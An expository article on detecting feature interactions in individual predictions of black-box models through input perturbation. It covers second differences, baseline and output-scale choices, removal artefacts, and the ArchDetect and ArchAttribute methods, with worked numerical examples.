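# Detecting feature interactions in a single prediction by perturbing the input

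## What a local interaction is and what a black-box test can measure

Many machine-learning models turn an input with many parts into a single score. A sentiment classifier takes the words of a film review and returns a number for how positive the review is. An image classifier takes the regions of a photograph and returns a score for a label such as "cat". Researchers commonly explain one such score by giving each part of the input, or feature, a number for its share in the result. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, both work this way.

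A list that gives each feature a fixed share of the prediction can't show how features act jointly. For example, a classifier might score "good" as positive, "bad" as negative, "not good" as negative and "not bad" as positive. Adding "not" lowers the score of "good" but raises the score of "bad", so no fixed contribution for "not" can produce all four scores. Its effect depends on the word next to it, and statisticians and machine-learning researchers call that dependence a feature interaction.

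An analyst who wants to find the interactions behind one prediction may have no access to the model's weights. In that case, the analyst can only feed the model altered copies of the input and record the outputs. Much of this method's appeal is that it works the same way on a neural network, an ensemble of decision trees or a commercial service behind an interface.

### Switching features on and off

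The test needs two inputs. The instance, written x*, is the input whose prediction the analyst wants to explain. The baseline, written x′, supplies a stand-in value for every feature, ideally one that carries no signal. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, a conference paper of 2020, put an underscore in place of each word for text and used an all-zero image for photographs. (Which baseline to use is a harder matter than it looks.)

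Each feature can be on, with its value from the instance, or off, with its value from the baseline. The value function v(S) is the model's output when S is the set of features that are on. If the review is "bad awful movie" and S contains only "awful", the model receives "_ awful _" and v(S) is the score it returns. The prediction under study is v(S) with every feature on, and v(∅) is the output on the baseline.

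*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) treats the network as a function on subsets of features, which is still the standard construction. *The Query Channel* (2026) describes LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampling method for SHAP scores, as drawing random on/off masks around an input and fitting a linear function of the mask to the outputs. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) builds the same hybrids between two endpoints but subtracts the baseline output so that the empty set has value zero. This subtraction cancels out of the quantity that matters for interactions.

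That quantity starts from the effect of one feature. Choose a set T of other features to leave on, the context. Switching on feature i in that context changes the output by v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T). Now switch on another feature, j, and measure the effect of i again. The second difference is the change in the effect of i:

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

The expression is symmetric in i and j, so the analyst can track the effect of either feature. If the expression is zero, feature i has the same effect in context T whether or not j is present.

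*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) traces the study of interactions to nineteenth-century factorial designs at the Rothamsted Experimental Station in England, agricultural trials that cover every combination of the treatments. It credits Fisher's *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926) with arguing that only such designs give information about interactions. In the early 2000s, economists applied the calculation to fitted models. *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, by Norton, Wang and Ai, writes the same four terms as a "discrete double difference" of predicted probabilities.

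### Why four outputs are enough for two features

Tsang and her... 

*(Correction: the unfinished line just above is a slip and should be deleted. The paragraph begins here.)*

Tsang and colleagues define interaction as a property of the model's function. Features i and j interact unless the function can be written as a sum of two parts, one that leaves out i and one that leaves out j. A larger set of features interacts if the function cannot be written as a sum of parts that each leave out at least one member of the set. *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees* (Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of sin(x₁ + x₂) + x₁x₃, where feature 1 interacts with 2 and with 3, but 2 and 3 do not interact. The paper also warns against confusing interaction with correlation, since two features can be correlated in the data and still affect the output separately.

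Four outputs are enough to check whether two features have additive effects at the tested values, because each feature takes only two values in the test. An additive function may be nonlinear in each feature, but at these values it equals a constant plus a fixed amount for each feature that is on. The constant is v(∅), and the amounts are v({i}) − v(∅) and v({j}) − v(∅). With both features on, an additive function would therefore output v({i}) + v({j}) − v(∅). The second difference is the actual output minus this value, and it is zero exactly when the four outputs fit a sum of separate effects.

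With more features the same must hold in every context. Suppose the second difference of i and j is zero whatever else is on. Then for any set S,

v(S) = v(S without i) + [v(S without j) − v(S without i and j)]

The first term does not depend on i and the bracket does not depend on j, so this is the split that the definition requires. Conversely, if such a split exists, the second difference cancels to zero in every context. A single nonzero value therefore proves a local interaction, meaning a nonzero second difference in at least one context built from the instance and the baseline. Finding zero in one context does not rule out an interaction, because the pair may interact in an untested context.

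Even if all the measured differences were zero, that result would cover only the hybrids between one instance and one baseline. The function ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, contains an interaction by the definition above. For the instance (1, 1) and a baseline of (−1, −1), the four outputs are 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the second difference is 2. With a baseline of (0, 0), the outputs are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the second difference is 0 because the function is linear on the square with these four inputs as corners.

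In a trained network, the second difference is rarely exactly zero for any pair of features, so in practice, detecting interactions means ranking the pairs by strength and choosing a cutoff.

### Detection and attribution

Imagine a sentiment classifier whose output is a logit, the raw class score before conversion to a probability, with lower values for more negative reviews. For the words "bad" and "awful" it returns these invented numbers:

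| Words present | Logit |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "bad" | −3 |
| "awful" | −3 |
| both | −4 |

The second difference is −4 + 3 + 3 + 0 = +2, so the words interact. "Awful" lowers the score by 3 on its own but by only 1 when "bad" is present. The sign is positive because the two words overlap, which puts the actual score 2 above the −6 that their separate effects would add up to. The pair's joint effect, the output with both words minus the output with neither, is still negative, at −4.

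Detection determines which features interact and how strongly, and +2 is the right number for that. Attribution assigns a feature or a set of features its share of the prediction, which is −4 for the pair as a whole. Tsang and colleagues use this distinction to object to methods that take the second difference as the pair's attribution. A user who sees a positive score beside "bad, awful" may wrongly conclude that the model has made a mistake. Tsang and colleagues instead keep two scores, one from a detector named ArchDetect and one, the joint effect, from a companion named ArchAttribute.

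The objection is fair for a display that shows only pairs, but it does less damage to the underlying arithmetic. The scheme of Dhamdhere and colleagues gives each word in this example −3 and the pair +2, which add up to the total change of −4. The +2 is accurate as a correction to the single-word scores, but a reader may mistake it for the pair's whole contribution. With the joint effect, a reader may make the opposite error and mistake the words' separate contributions for an interaction, since two words that each contribute −2 and do not interact would also have a joint effect of −4.

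The second difference also does not identify the kind of interaction. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, points out that an OR function with both inputs active and an AND function with one input inactive receive the same pairwise value. For OR with instance (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the output is 1 when either or both features are on and 0 when neither is, so the second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. For AND with instance (1, 0) and baseline (0, 1), the output is 1 only for the hybrid (1, 1), which takes the first feature from the instance and the second from the baseline, so the second difference is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. The interactions differ because either input alone is enough to produce a 1 in the OR case, while in the AND case the second input's actual value of 0 prevents the first from having any effect.

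In Oh's tests on synthetic functions, interaction values alone never separated these two situations. Labels that also used each feature's effect alone, its effect in context and the effect of the remaining features identified the two situations with an accuracy of 0.74 to 0.76. Reducing the four outputs to a single difference discards information, so all four are worth keeping.

### More than two features, and the price of a full test

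Some interactions involve more than two features. Tsang and colleagues give the example of a cat classifier whose score is high only if ear, nose and fur are all present. If the score is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, the second difference of ear and nose is 1 when fur is present and 0 when it is absent, because without fur the score is always 0. The third difference is the difference between these two values, 1 − 0 = 1, and it measures the three-way interaction in the same way as the second difference measures a pairwise one.

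Dhamdhere and colleagues give the general rule: the difference for a set of features equals the difference for the set without one member, computed with that member on, minus the same difference computed with it off. So if the full set's difference is nonzero, the smaller set interacts in at least one of those two contexts. Repeating this step, dropping a different feature each time, shows that every pair in the original set has a nonzero second difference in some context. An interaction among ten features therefore appears in all 45 of its pairs, so a detector that searches for pairs may still find larger groups.

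A three-way interaction requires all three pairs of its features to interact. Sorokina and colleagues, who credit this observation to earlier work by Hooker, use it to save effort by testing a triple only if all three of its pairs interact. But three interacting pairs don't guarantee a three-way interaction. Every pair interacts in x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃, for example, yet there is no three-way interaction because the function is a sum of parts that each leave out one feature.

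Because two features interact if their second difference is nonzero in at least one context, a full test needs the model's output on all 2^p hybrids of p features. A review of 20 words takes 1,048,576 queries. The same outputs serve all 190 pairs, but none can safely be skipped, because each pair has 262,144 possible contexts and may interact in only one of them. For example, if the model responds only when all 20 words are present, every pair has a second difference of zero except in the context where the other 18 words are present. At 100 queries a second, the full test takes just under three hours for 20 words and more than three hundred years for 40.

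Every practical detector therefore tests only some contexts. ArchDetect uses two for each pair, one with all other features on and one with all of them off. Shapley interaction indices are weighted averages over all contexts. The exact sum takes exponential time, so analysts usually estimate it from a sample or compute it on a short list of important features.

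## Choosing the features, the output and the replacement values

Before computing any second difference, an analyst has to choose which parts of the input count as features, which model output to record, and what replaces a feature that is off. Even with the same model, changing any of these choices can make an additive pair interact or a real interaction disappear.

### What counts as one feature

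BERT, a 2018 Google language model that many sentiment classifiers build on, takes text as tokens. A common word is one token, while a rare word is split into fragments, so "unwatchable" may become three tokens. With one switch per token, a detector would probably report strong interactions among those fragments, because none of them means much alone. That result would be correct but useless to someone reading the review. For most purposes, it is better to use one switch per word, covering all its fragments.

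Larger units require fewer queries. A 400-word document contains 79,800 pairs of words, but if it has 20 sentences, it has only 190 pairs of sentences. But larger units also lower the resolution. If "not" and "good" are in the same sentence, they always switch together, so no sentence-level test can detect that they interact.

Interactions between units can also cancel. Suppose that a is a single word, and that unit B consists of two words, b₁ and b₂. Write Δ(a, B | T) for the second difference of a and B in context T. Adding and subtracting the effect of a in the context T ∪ {b₁} gives

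Δ(a, B | T) = Δ(a, b₁ | T) + Δ(a, b₂ | T ∪ {b₁})

If the two terms on the right are +2 and −2, they cancel and the test on the larger unit returns zero. A zero between two sentences is therefore weak evidence that their words act separately, although a nonzero value does prove that some word in one unit interacts with some word in the other.

Single pixels make poor features for images, because a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them and changing one rarely changes the output. Image studies therefore perturb whole regions, either square patches on a fixed grid or superpixels, which are connected regions of similar pixels. Tsang and colleagues used superpixels from the Quickshift algorithm. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) mostly used patches of 16 by 16 pixels, 196 to an image, and repeated some tests with superpixels on images that split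 into more than 130 of them.

Superpixels tend to follow the edges of objects, so a region is more likely to be something a reader can name, such as an ear or a strip of sky, and a detected pair is easier to describe. They also vary in size, and a large region usually has a larger effect than a small one. Removing a superpixel leaves a hole in the shape of whatever was there, and that shape may reveal the object. Patches avoid both problems but cut through objects. They suit vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of square patches, because a patch can match a token.

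The model doesn't accept switches, so the analyst also needs a rule that turns a set of switches back into an input. For an image, each pixel keeps its own value if its region is on and takes the baseline value if its region is off. For text, the rule keeps the tokens of every word that is on and replaces every other word's tokens with one placeholder per token, so that the remaining words keep their positions. Editing the list of tokens is safer than editing the written text, because altered text may split into tokens differently.

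Some parts of the input can be kept in every perturbed version. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) used several datasets that pair a query with a document, and they never removed any of the query because it usually determines how the model should process the document. A part that is never removed can't appear in any detected interacting pair, but it influences every output, so the interactions found in the document hold only for that query.

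### Logits and probabilities

A two-class classifier produces a logit z and converts it to a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z). Because this function is nonlinear, features can interact on the probability scale but not on the logit scale, or vice versa.

| Features on | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.50 |
| i | 2 | 0.88 |
| j | 2 | 0.88 |
| both | 4 | 0.98 |

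Suppose the logit is 4 with both features present, 2 with either one alone and 0 with neither. The logits are additive, since 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, but the probabilities give 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28, which would look like a substantial interaction. Each feature adds 2 to the logit, which multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, whether or not the other is present. But a probability can't exceed 1, so whichever feature is added second has less room to raise it.

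An interaction can also appear in the logits but not in the probabilities. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.90 are additive, but the corresponding logits are 0, 0.85, 0.85 and 2.20, which have a second difference of 0.50.

Probabilities also make interaction scores hard to compare across contexts. Suppose the other words of a review already push the logit to 6. The same two features then produce logits of 6, 8, 8 and 10, which are still additive, but the second difference of the probabilities is now about −0.002. A detector that uses probabilities would score this pair about 150 times higher in the earlier context than in this one, although each feature adds 2 to the logit in both. It would also miss most real interactions in any context where the model is already confident.

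For this reason the logit is the usual choice. Tsang and colleagues use a class logit as the model's output, and so does *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a recent survey of attribution methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026). But the choice can vary even within one method. Jain and colleagues fitted LIME's linear function to logits, while Hase and colleagues fitted it to predicted probabilities. Probabilities make sense for measuring how many percentage points two features jointly add to the chance of an outcome, and the economists Norton, Wang and Ai used them.

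*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 explanation methods that remove features, some of which analyze the loss, the penalty for a wrong answer, instead of the prediction. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. For the four inputs in the table, the second difference of this loss is +0.46. The same additive pair therefore gives 0, −0.28 or +0.46, depending on which output the analyst records.

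With several classes, the model has one logit per class, and each probability depends on all of them. Two regions of a photograph may simply add their effects on the "cat" logit but interact in the "dog" logit. The probability of "cat" would then contain an interaction unrelated to the evidence for a cat.

A single logit can mislead too. If a sentiment model has separate logits for "positive" and "negative", and the interaction between "not" and "bad" adds 3 to both, either logit will show an interaction that doesn't affect the probabilities. Using the positive logit minus the negative one avoids this, and with two classes this difference fully determines the probabilities.

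### How the baseline sets the size of an interaction

The simplest interaction is a product, f = x₁x₂. Its second difference is

x₁\*x₂\* − x₁\*x₂′ − x₁′x₂\* + x₁′x₂′ = (x₁\* − x₁′)(x₂\* − x₂′)

so the score depends on how far each feature's value in the instance lies from its baseline. For the instance (1, 1), three baselines give three different answers:

| Baseline | Both on | One on | Neither on | Second difference |
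|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every row uses the same function, whose two features interact by definition. In the last row the instance equals the baseline, so switching the features on or off does nothing. The same happens in any model when a feature's actual value equals its baseline value. Switching the feature leaves the input unchanged, so its second difference with every other feature is zero in every context, and no detector that works by switching features can find its interactions.

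In images, replacing a black object with a black baseline leaves the image unchanged, so the detector can't tell whether the model relies on the object. A dark object loses most of its score because replacing it changes the image only slightly. In tabular data, a baseline of averages hides the effect of income for anyone with an average income.

Tsang and colleagues start from a formula that divides the second difference by the step sizes h₁ = |x₁\* − x₁′| and h₂ = |x₂\* − x₂′|. This turns a total change into a rate per unit of each feature, which approximates the mixed partial derivative. For the product function, it gives the first two rows the same value, since 1/(1 × 1) and 0.25/(0.5 × 0.5) are both 1. The last row becomes 0/0, which is undefined.

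The rate isn't always what an analyst wants, because it depends on the units of the data. If a loan applicant's income differs from the baseline by 30,000 dollars, the step is 30,000 when the table lists income in dollars and 30 when it lists income in thousands. Switching from dollars to thousands therefore multiplies every score that involves income by 1,000. The undivided second difference doesn't change, because the model's four outputs are the same. Division also inflates the scores of features that barely differ from the baseline, because a tiny numerator divided by a tiny denominator can give a large ratio.

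For words, the step size has no obvious meaning, since no one measures the distance between "awful" and an underscore. In their text and image experiments, Tsang and colleagues set both step sizes to 1. The score is then the plain second difference, and the natural reading is that one unit of change means switching a feature on or off. However, the score still depends on the distance between instance and baseline, so two pairs with equal scores may have very different rates.

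### Placeholders, blurs and samples from the data

Tsang and colleagues use the phrase "not very bad" to justify their underscore placeholder. Small changes to the word vector for "not" change the prediction a great deal, but such changes matter less as the vector moves toward the one for the underscore. Tsang and colleagues conclude that the underscore doesn't specifically interact with "very bad". They offer this as an intuition, and it could fail for a particular model, for example if underscores stand for censored words or blanks in forms in its training text.

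Models such as BERT also have a special mask token, which replaced some of the words in the training text while the model learned to predict them. The token never appears in ordinary text or in the labeled examples that developers later use to train a classifier.

Deletion needs no placeholder, so it works through any interface that accepts text. But it leaves no mark where words were removed, as a placeholder would, so it can create phrases that the author never wrote. Deleting "only", "funny" and "but" from "not only funny but good" leaves "not good", and the detector may then report an interaction between "not" and "good", which have little to do with each other in the original sentence.

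Two other ways of removing a word require access to the model's internals, so an analyst who can only send text to a commercial service can't use them. One replaces the token's vector with zeros, and the other changes the attention mask so that the network ignores the token's position.

The usual replacement for an image region is a single color. A region filled with zeros is black if the zeros are raw pixel values. But many image pipelines subtract the average color of the training data before the image enters the network, and a zero inserted after that step represents the average color. Other choices are a random color, random noise or a blurred copy of the region. Blurring doesn't remove all of the region's information. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell the label of photographs after blurring them entirely, so information from a region that is meant to be absent still reaches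 the output.

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) studied the choice of baseline for integrated gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the instance. They described the assumptions implicit in each baseline, and their maps of important pixels changed considerably with the baseline color.

Instead of using a fixed value, one can sample replacements from data and average the outputs. The marginal version draws values for the absent features from the dataset, ignoring the features that are on. The conditional version draws them from cases that match the features that are on, so that the combined input looks realistic. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only if the features are independent. Covert and colleagues argue that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard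 axioms of probability.

The conditional version can report interactions in a function that has none, which is a serious flaw in a method for detecting them. Take the additive function f = x₁ + x₂ and a dataset in which both features are always equal, half the time 0 and half the time 1. For the instance (1, 1), the output with both features on is 2. With only the first on, every matching case has x₂ = 1, so the conditional average is also 2, and the same holds with only the second on. With neither on, the average is 1. The second difference is therefore 2 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −1, when it should be 0 for an additive function. The apparent interaction comes from the correlation between the features, a confusion that Sorokina and colleagues warned against.

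Marginal sampling gives 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0 in this example. In general it can't create an interaction in an additive function, because the second difference is zero for every fixed baseline and so the average is zero too. But it can hide an interaction when positive and negative second differences cancel. For f = x₁x₂, the instance (0, 0) and four equally likely baselines (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the second differences are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Their average is zero, even though the features interact under every baseline. An analyst who samples baselines should therefore compute the second difference for each one and average the absolute or squared values.

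### When the removal itself moves the prediction

All these replacements produce out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those the model was trained on. If the model's output shifts because of the placeholders rather than the missing word, that shift becomes part of the second difference.

Placeholders create false interactions when their total effect on the logit isn't proportional to how many there are. If each placeholder lowered the logit by a fixed amount, the effect would be additive and would cancel in the second difference. But suppose a model is additive in its real words and loses 0.1 × m² from its logit when the input contains m placeholders. Every pair of words then has a second difference of −0.2 in every context, and a detector would report that all the words interact.

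Hase and colleagues measured how much the method of removal matters for text. They trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, with ten random seeds each, on two tasks. In SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in SST-2, whether a sentence from a film review is positive. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways and compared the remaining accuracy. Every method removed the same tokens, so the gaps between methods come from how the tokens were removed.

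The attention mask and the mask token did best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.61 points of accuracy for BERT and up to 5.48 points for RoBERTa. On SST-2, zero vectors trailed the mask token by up to 10.45 points for BERT, and deletion trailed the attention mask by up to 4.72 points for RoBERTa. The most elaborate method, which averages the classifier's predictions over replacement words proposed by a language model, often did worst and was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method.

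That last result fits poorly with the theoretical case for conditional sampling. Replacement words may add sentiment of their own, particularly when only a fifth of the sentence remains to condition on. Hase and colleagues also acknowledge that accuracy is only a proxy for how unfamiliar an input is to the model. They didn't test the underscore that Tsang and colleagues used.

The distortion is easier to see in images. Jain and colleagues removed patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a small vision transformer. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50 and deleted the corresponding tokens for the transformer, which accepts a sequence of any length.

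As more patches were blacked out, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was blacked out, most of its new predictions were unrelated to the photograph. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. The transformer usually kept its original prediction or moved to a related class.

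A single black square doesn't look like a crossword puzzle, but many together can, so this error comes from an interaction among the removed regions, which a second difference can pick up. Jain and colleagues found much the same bias when they used the average color, a random color for each image or random colors for each pixel instead of black. Blurring reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The bias also appeared with superpixels, in other convolutional networks and with patches of other sizes, though very large patches reduced it. Even with blacked-out pixels, the transformer was much less affected than ResNet-50, and deleting the corresponding tokens instead worked better still.

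In the same study, Jain and colleagues tested how much explanations depend on the replacement color. They ran LIME on each image with eight colors, every combination of full or zero red, green and blue, and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colors. For ResNet-50, the agreement was almost as low as between random rankings. For the transformer with deleted tokens, it was perfect by construction, because deleting tokens involves no replacement color.

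In a more informative test, the researchers removed the top-ranked patches to see whether the prediction changed. On ResNet-50, removing patches in random order flipped predictions about as fast as removing them in LIME's order. On the transformer, LIME's ranking did clearly better than both a random ranking and LIME's ranking on ResNet-50.

These findings concern single regions, and neither study scored interactions. But an interaction score combines four outputs rather than two, so there is little reason to expect it to be steadier than a single-region score. Tsang and colleagues used their all-zero baseline on ResNet152, a deeper network of the same convolutional family.

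One objection to such unnatural inputs, which Hase and colleagues trace to earlier work, is that nobody can tell whether a drop in performance comes from missing information or from an unfamiliar input. They find this argument too weak for a single trained model, since it is clear that the analyst replaced some features and the output moved. Likewise, by the definition of interaction, a nonzero second difference is a fact about the function even if it appears only on unnatural inputs, so in that sense it is not an error.

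Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the output on a placeholder that never occurred in training depends heavily on the random seed and on settings that the developers chose for other reasons. They give the example of a classifier trained on single words. Removing the word always leaves only the mask token, and nothing in the training data determines the output for that input.

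Interaction scores are also sensitive to the baseline output v(∅), which has a plus sign in the second difference of every pair tested with all other features off. If retraining with a different seed raises v(∅) by 1 and leaves the other outputs unchanged, all these second differences rise by 1. A pair that scored −1 now scores 0 and drops out of the ranking, while a pair that scored 0 now scores 1 and enters it.

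One remedy is to train the model on inputs with missing features. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training example that kept the label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on intact inputs fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Accuracy on inputs with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost vanished. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random, and LIME's rankings for it became clearly better than random ones.

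Retraining produces a different model, whose interactions may differ from the original's. It works best if the developers plan to deploy the retrained version, because the explanation then describes the model that makes the predictions. For a vision transformer, Jain and colleagues found retraining unnecessary because deleting tokens within the original model already avoided most of the bias. Retraining and token deletion both require more access than sending inputs and reading outputs. An analyst without that access can only choose the least disruptive replacement and check whether the results hold with a different baseline.

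### Repeating a detection under several baselines

A conference reviewer of the paper by Tsang and colleagues asked whether a white baseline would give the same interactions as a black one. Another doubted that a truly uninformative baseline is easy to find for deep networks on common datasets. The following procedure tests how much a detected interaction depends on the baseline and requires only queries to the model.

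1. Fix the features, the output, the contexts and the number of top pairs to keep, and use the same settings for every run. If the segmentation of an image changes together with the baseline, the two effects are impossible to separate.

2. Choose baselines that fail in different ways. For text these could be the underscore, the mask token if the interface accepts it, and deletion. For images, they could be black, the dataset's average color, a blurred copy and a few photographs drawn at random from the data. Black, white and gray alone are too similar, because all three leave hard-edged holes.

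3. Record v(∅) for each baseline. A review made only of placeholders should not come out as strongly negative, and a blank image should not come out as a confident "maze". If one does, the placeholder carries a signal, and scores from the context with all other features off are suspect.

4. For each baseline, check which features barely differ from their replacement. Mark their pairs as untestable under that baseline instead of recording them as zero.

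5. Run the detector separately for each baseline, and save all four outputs for every pair and context. With ArchDetect's two contexts, a 20-word review takes 422 queries per baseline. Five baselines take 2,106, because the only input they share is the unaltered review.

6. Compare the lists of top pairs by dividing the number of pairs that two lists share by the number that appear in either. Two lists of ten that share six pairs score 6/14, or 0.43. Chance agreement is low: two random lists of ten out of 190 pairs share about half a pair on average.

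7. Look at the four outputs for any pair that ranks high under some baselines and low under others. If the disagreement comes from a feature that matches its replacement, the baselines that do test the pair should decide. If only one baseline produces the interaction, and its v(∅) is also out of line with the rest, the placeholder is the likely cause. Some disagreements have no such explanation. As with the ReLU function earlier, two baselines can give different values that are both correct for the comparison they make.

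8. Report each pair with its range of scores and the baselines under which it appeared, together with the feature unit and the output scale. Sarpong and Commey ask for similar disclosure in their ten-item checklist for studies that attribute predictions to features, on the grounds that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

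## Scoring and grouping pairs with ArchDetect

Once an analyst has chosen the features, output and baseline, ArchDetect reduces hundreds of second differences to a short list of interactions. It tests every pair of features in its two contexts, ranks the pairs and merges the strongest ones into groups. ArchAttribute then scores the groups. Tsang and colleagues call the two methods together Archipelago, because they isolate "islands" of interacting features.

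### The algorithm and its cost

Write N for the set of all p features. The whole procedure has six steps.

1. Query the model on the instance, the baseline, each feature alone, each pair alone, the instance without each single feature and the instance without each pair.

2. For each pair, compute the second difference with all other features present, v(N) − v(N without i) − v(N without j) + v(N without i and j), and with all of them absent, v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅).

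3. Square both values and average the squares. The result is the pair's score. (For words and image regions, the step sizes in the original formula equal 1 and drop out.)

4. Rank the pairs by score and keep the top k.

5. Merge kept pairs that share a feature, and repeat until no two groups overlap. A feature that belongs to no kept pair stays in a group of its own.

6. Give each group I its ArchAttribute score, φ(I) = v(I) − v(∅), which is the output with only that group present minus the output on the baseline.

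Each pair needs eight outputs, so testing the 190 pairs of a 20-word review separately would take 1,520 queries. But the pairs share most of their outputs. The instance and the baseline take 2 queries, the single features take p alone and p removed, and the pairs take p(p − 1)/2 alone and as many removed. The total is

2 + 2p + p(p − 1) = p² + p + 2

This comes to 422 queries for 20 features and 1,642 for 40. At 100 queries a second, ArchDetect takes about 4 seconds for 20 features and 16 seconds for 40, while the full test would take almost three hours and more than three centuries, respectively.

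With five features the formula gives 32, which covers every possible hybrid. With fewer than five it counts some hybrids twice. Three features, for instance, have only eight hybrids. So for five features or fewer, the analyst already has the outputs to average over every context and has no reason to use only two contexts. For longer inputs, whether two contexts are enough depends on the model and the baseline.

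The last two steps take very little computation. Tsang and colleagues estimate that merging takes on the order of p² operations, and it needs no queries. ArchAttribute needs a new query only for a group of three or more features, because step 1 already recorded the outputs for single features and pairs. Forming such a group takes at least two kept pairs, so at most k/2 new queries are needed.

### A worked example

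Suppose a sentiment model returns these invented logits for the phrase "not very good":

| Words present | Logit |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "very" | 0 |
| "good" | 2 |
| "not", "very" | −0.5 |
| "not", "good" | −2 |
| "very", "good" | 3 |
| all three | −1 |

For "not" and "good", the second difference is −2 + 0.5 − 2 + 0 = −3.5 when "very" is absent and −1 + 0.5 − 3 + 0 = −3.5 when it is present. The other two pairs also have the same value in both contexts:

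| Pair | "Third word" present | "Third word" absent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not", "good" | −3.5 | −3.5 | 12.25 |
| "very", "good" | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| "not", "very" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The groups depend on how many pairs the analyst keeps:

| k | Groups and their ArchAttribute scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "not" −0.5, "very" 0, "good" 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | "not, good" −2, "very" 0 | −2 |
| 2 | "not, very, good" −1 | −1 |

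The phrase changes the logit from 0 to −1, so only the scores in the last row add up correctly. With k = 1 the sum is −2, because the cutoff dropped a real interaction of +1 between "very" and "good". The score of 0 for "very" in that row is also misleading, because adding "very" to "not good" raises the logit from −2 to −1.

### When the group scores add up

An attribution method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline to the instance. Tsang and colleagues prove that ArchAttribute is complete for groups that contain all of the model's interactions on inputs that mix feature values from the instance and the baseline.

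The proof uses the fact that, if no interaction crosses from one group to another, the model's output is a constant plus a separate function of each group. Switching on a single group changes only that group's function, so the group's score equals that change. Switching on the whole instance changes each function by the same amount as switching on its group alone, so the scores sum to the total change in output.

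The theorem does not cover groups built from the top k pairs when other pairs also interact. In the example, k = 1 leaves an interaction between two groups, so the proof does not apply. A trained network rarely has a second difference of exactly zero, so strictly speaking all of its features usually belong to one group. The theorem then holds trivially, because the only score is the total change. Any cutoff that splits the features of such a model into groups small enough to read makes the sum of the group scores only approximately equal to the total change.

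Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023), in *The Weighted Möbius Score*, account for the missing amount by splitting the output into one term for each set of features. A set's term is its joint effect minus the terms of all the smaller sets inside it. For a single word, this is its effect by itself, and for a pair, it is the second difference with everything else absent. In the example, the terms are −0.5 for "not", 2 for "good", −3.5 for "not, good", +1 for "very, good" and zero for all other sets, which sum to −1.

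ArchAttribute's score for a group is the sum of the terms whose features all lie in that group, so a term whose features lie in different groups is left out of every score. With k = 1, the missing term is the +1 for "very, good".

ArchDetect's second difference for a pair equals the pair's own term when all other features are absent, and the sum of every term that includes both features when all others are present. The cat classifier from earlier returns 1 only when ear, nose and fur are all present, so its only nonzero term is the three-way term, which is 1. Each pair therefore has a second difference of 0 when the third feature is absent and 1 when it is present, which gives a score of 0.5.

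All three pairs tie, so an analyst who keeps only one gets an arbitrary pair, such as ear and nose. ArchAttribute then gives 0 to both that pair and fur, and the explanation accounts for none of the score's rise from 0 to 1. With k = 2, the two kept pairs share a feature, so all three features merge into one group, which gets the full 1.

Comparing the sum with the true change requires no more model evaluations, because the model has already returned v(N) and v(∅). A large gap proves that the cut separated interacting features, but a small gap is much weaker evidence that it didn't, since dropped interactions can cancel. If one dropped pair has a term of +3 and another has −3, the sum equals the true change even though it omits both interactions.

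An analyst who needs the correct total without a larger k can also compute the score that Tsang and colleagues call Difference and average the two methods. Difference is v(N) − v(N without I), which is how much v falls when a group is switched off in the full instance. With k = 1 in the example, "not, good" gets −1 − 0 = −1 and "very" gets −1 + 2 = +1. These add up to 0, which is too high by 1, because both scores include the interaction between "very" and "good". Averaging the two methods gives −1.5 and +0.5, which add up to the correct total of −1.

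Averaging the two scores works for a term that crosses between two groups, because ArchAttribute leaves it out and Difference counts it twice. If a term spans three groups, Difference counts it three times and the average is wrong. The averaged score is also harder to explain, since it no longer describes the group on its own.

### What each group's score should be

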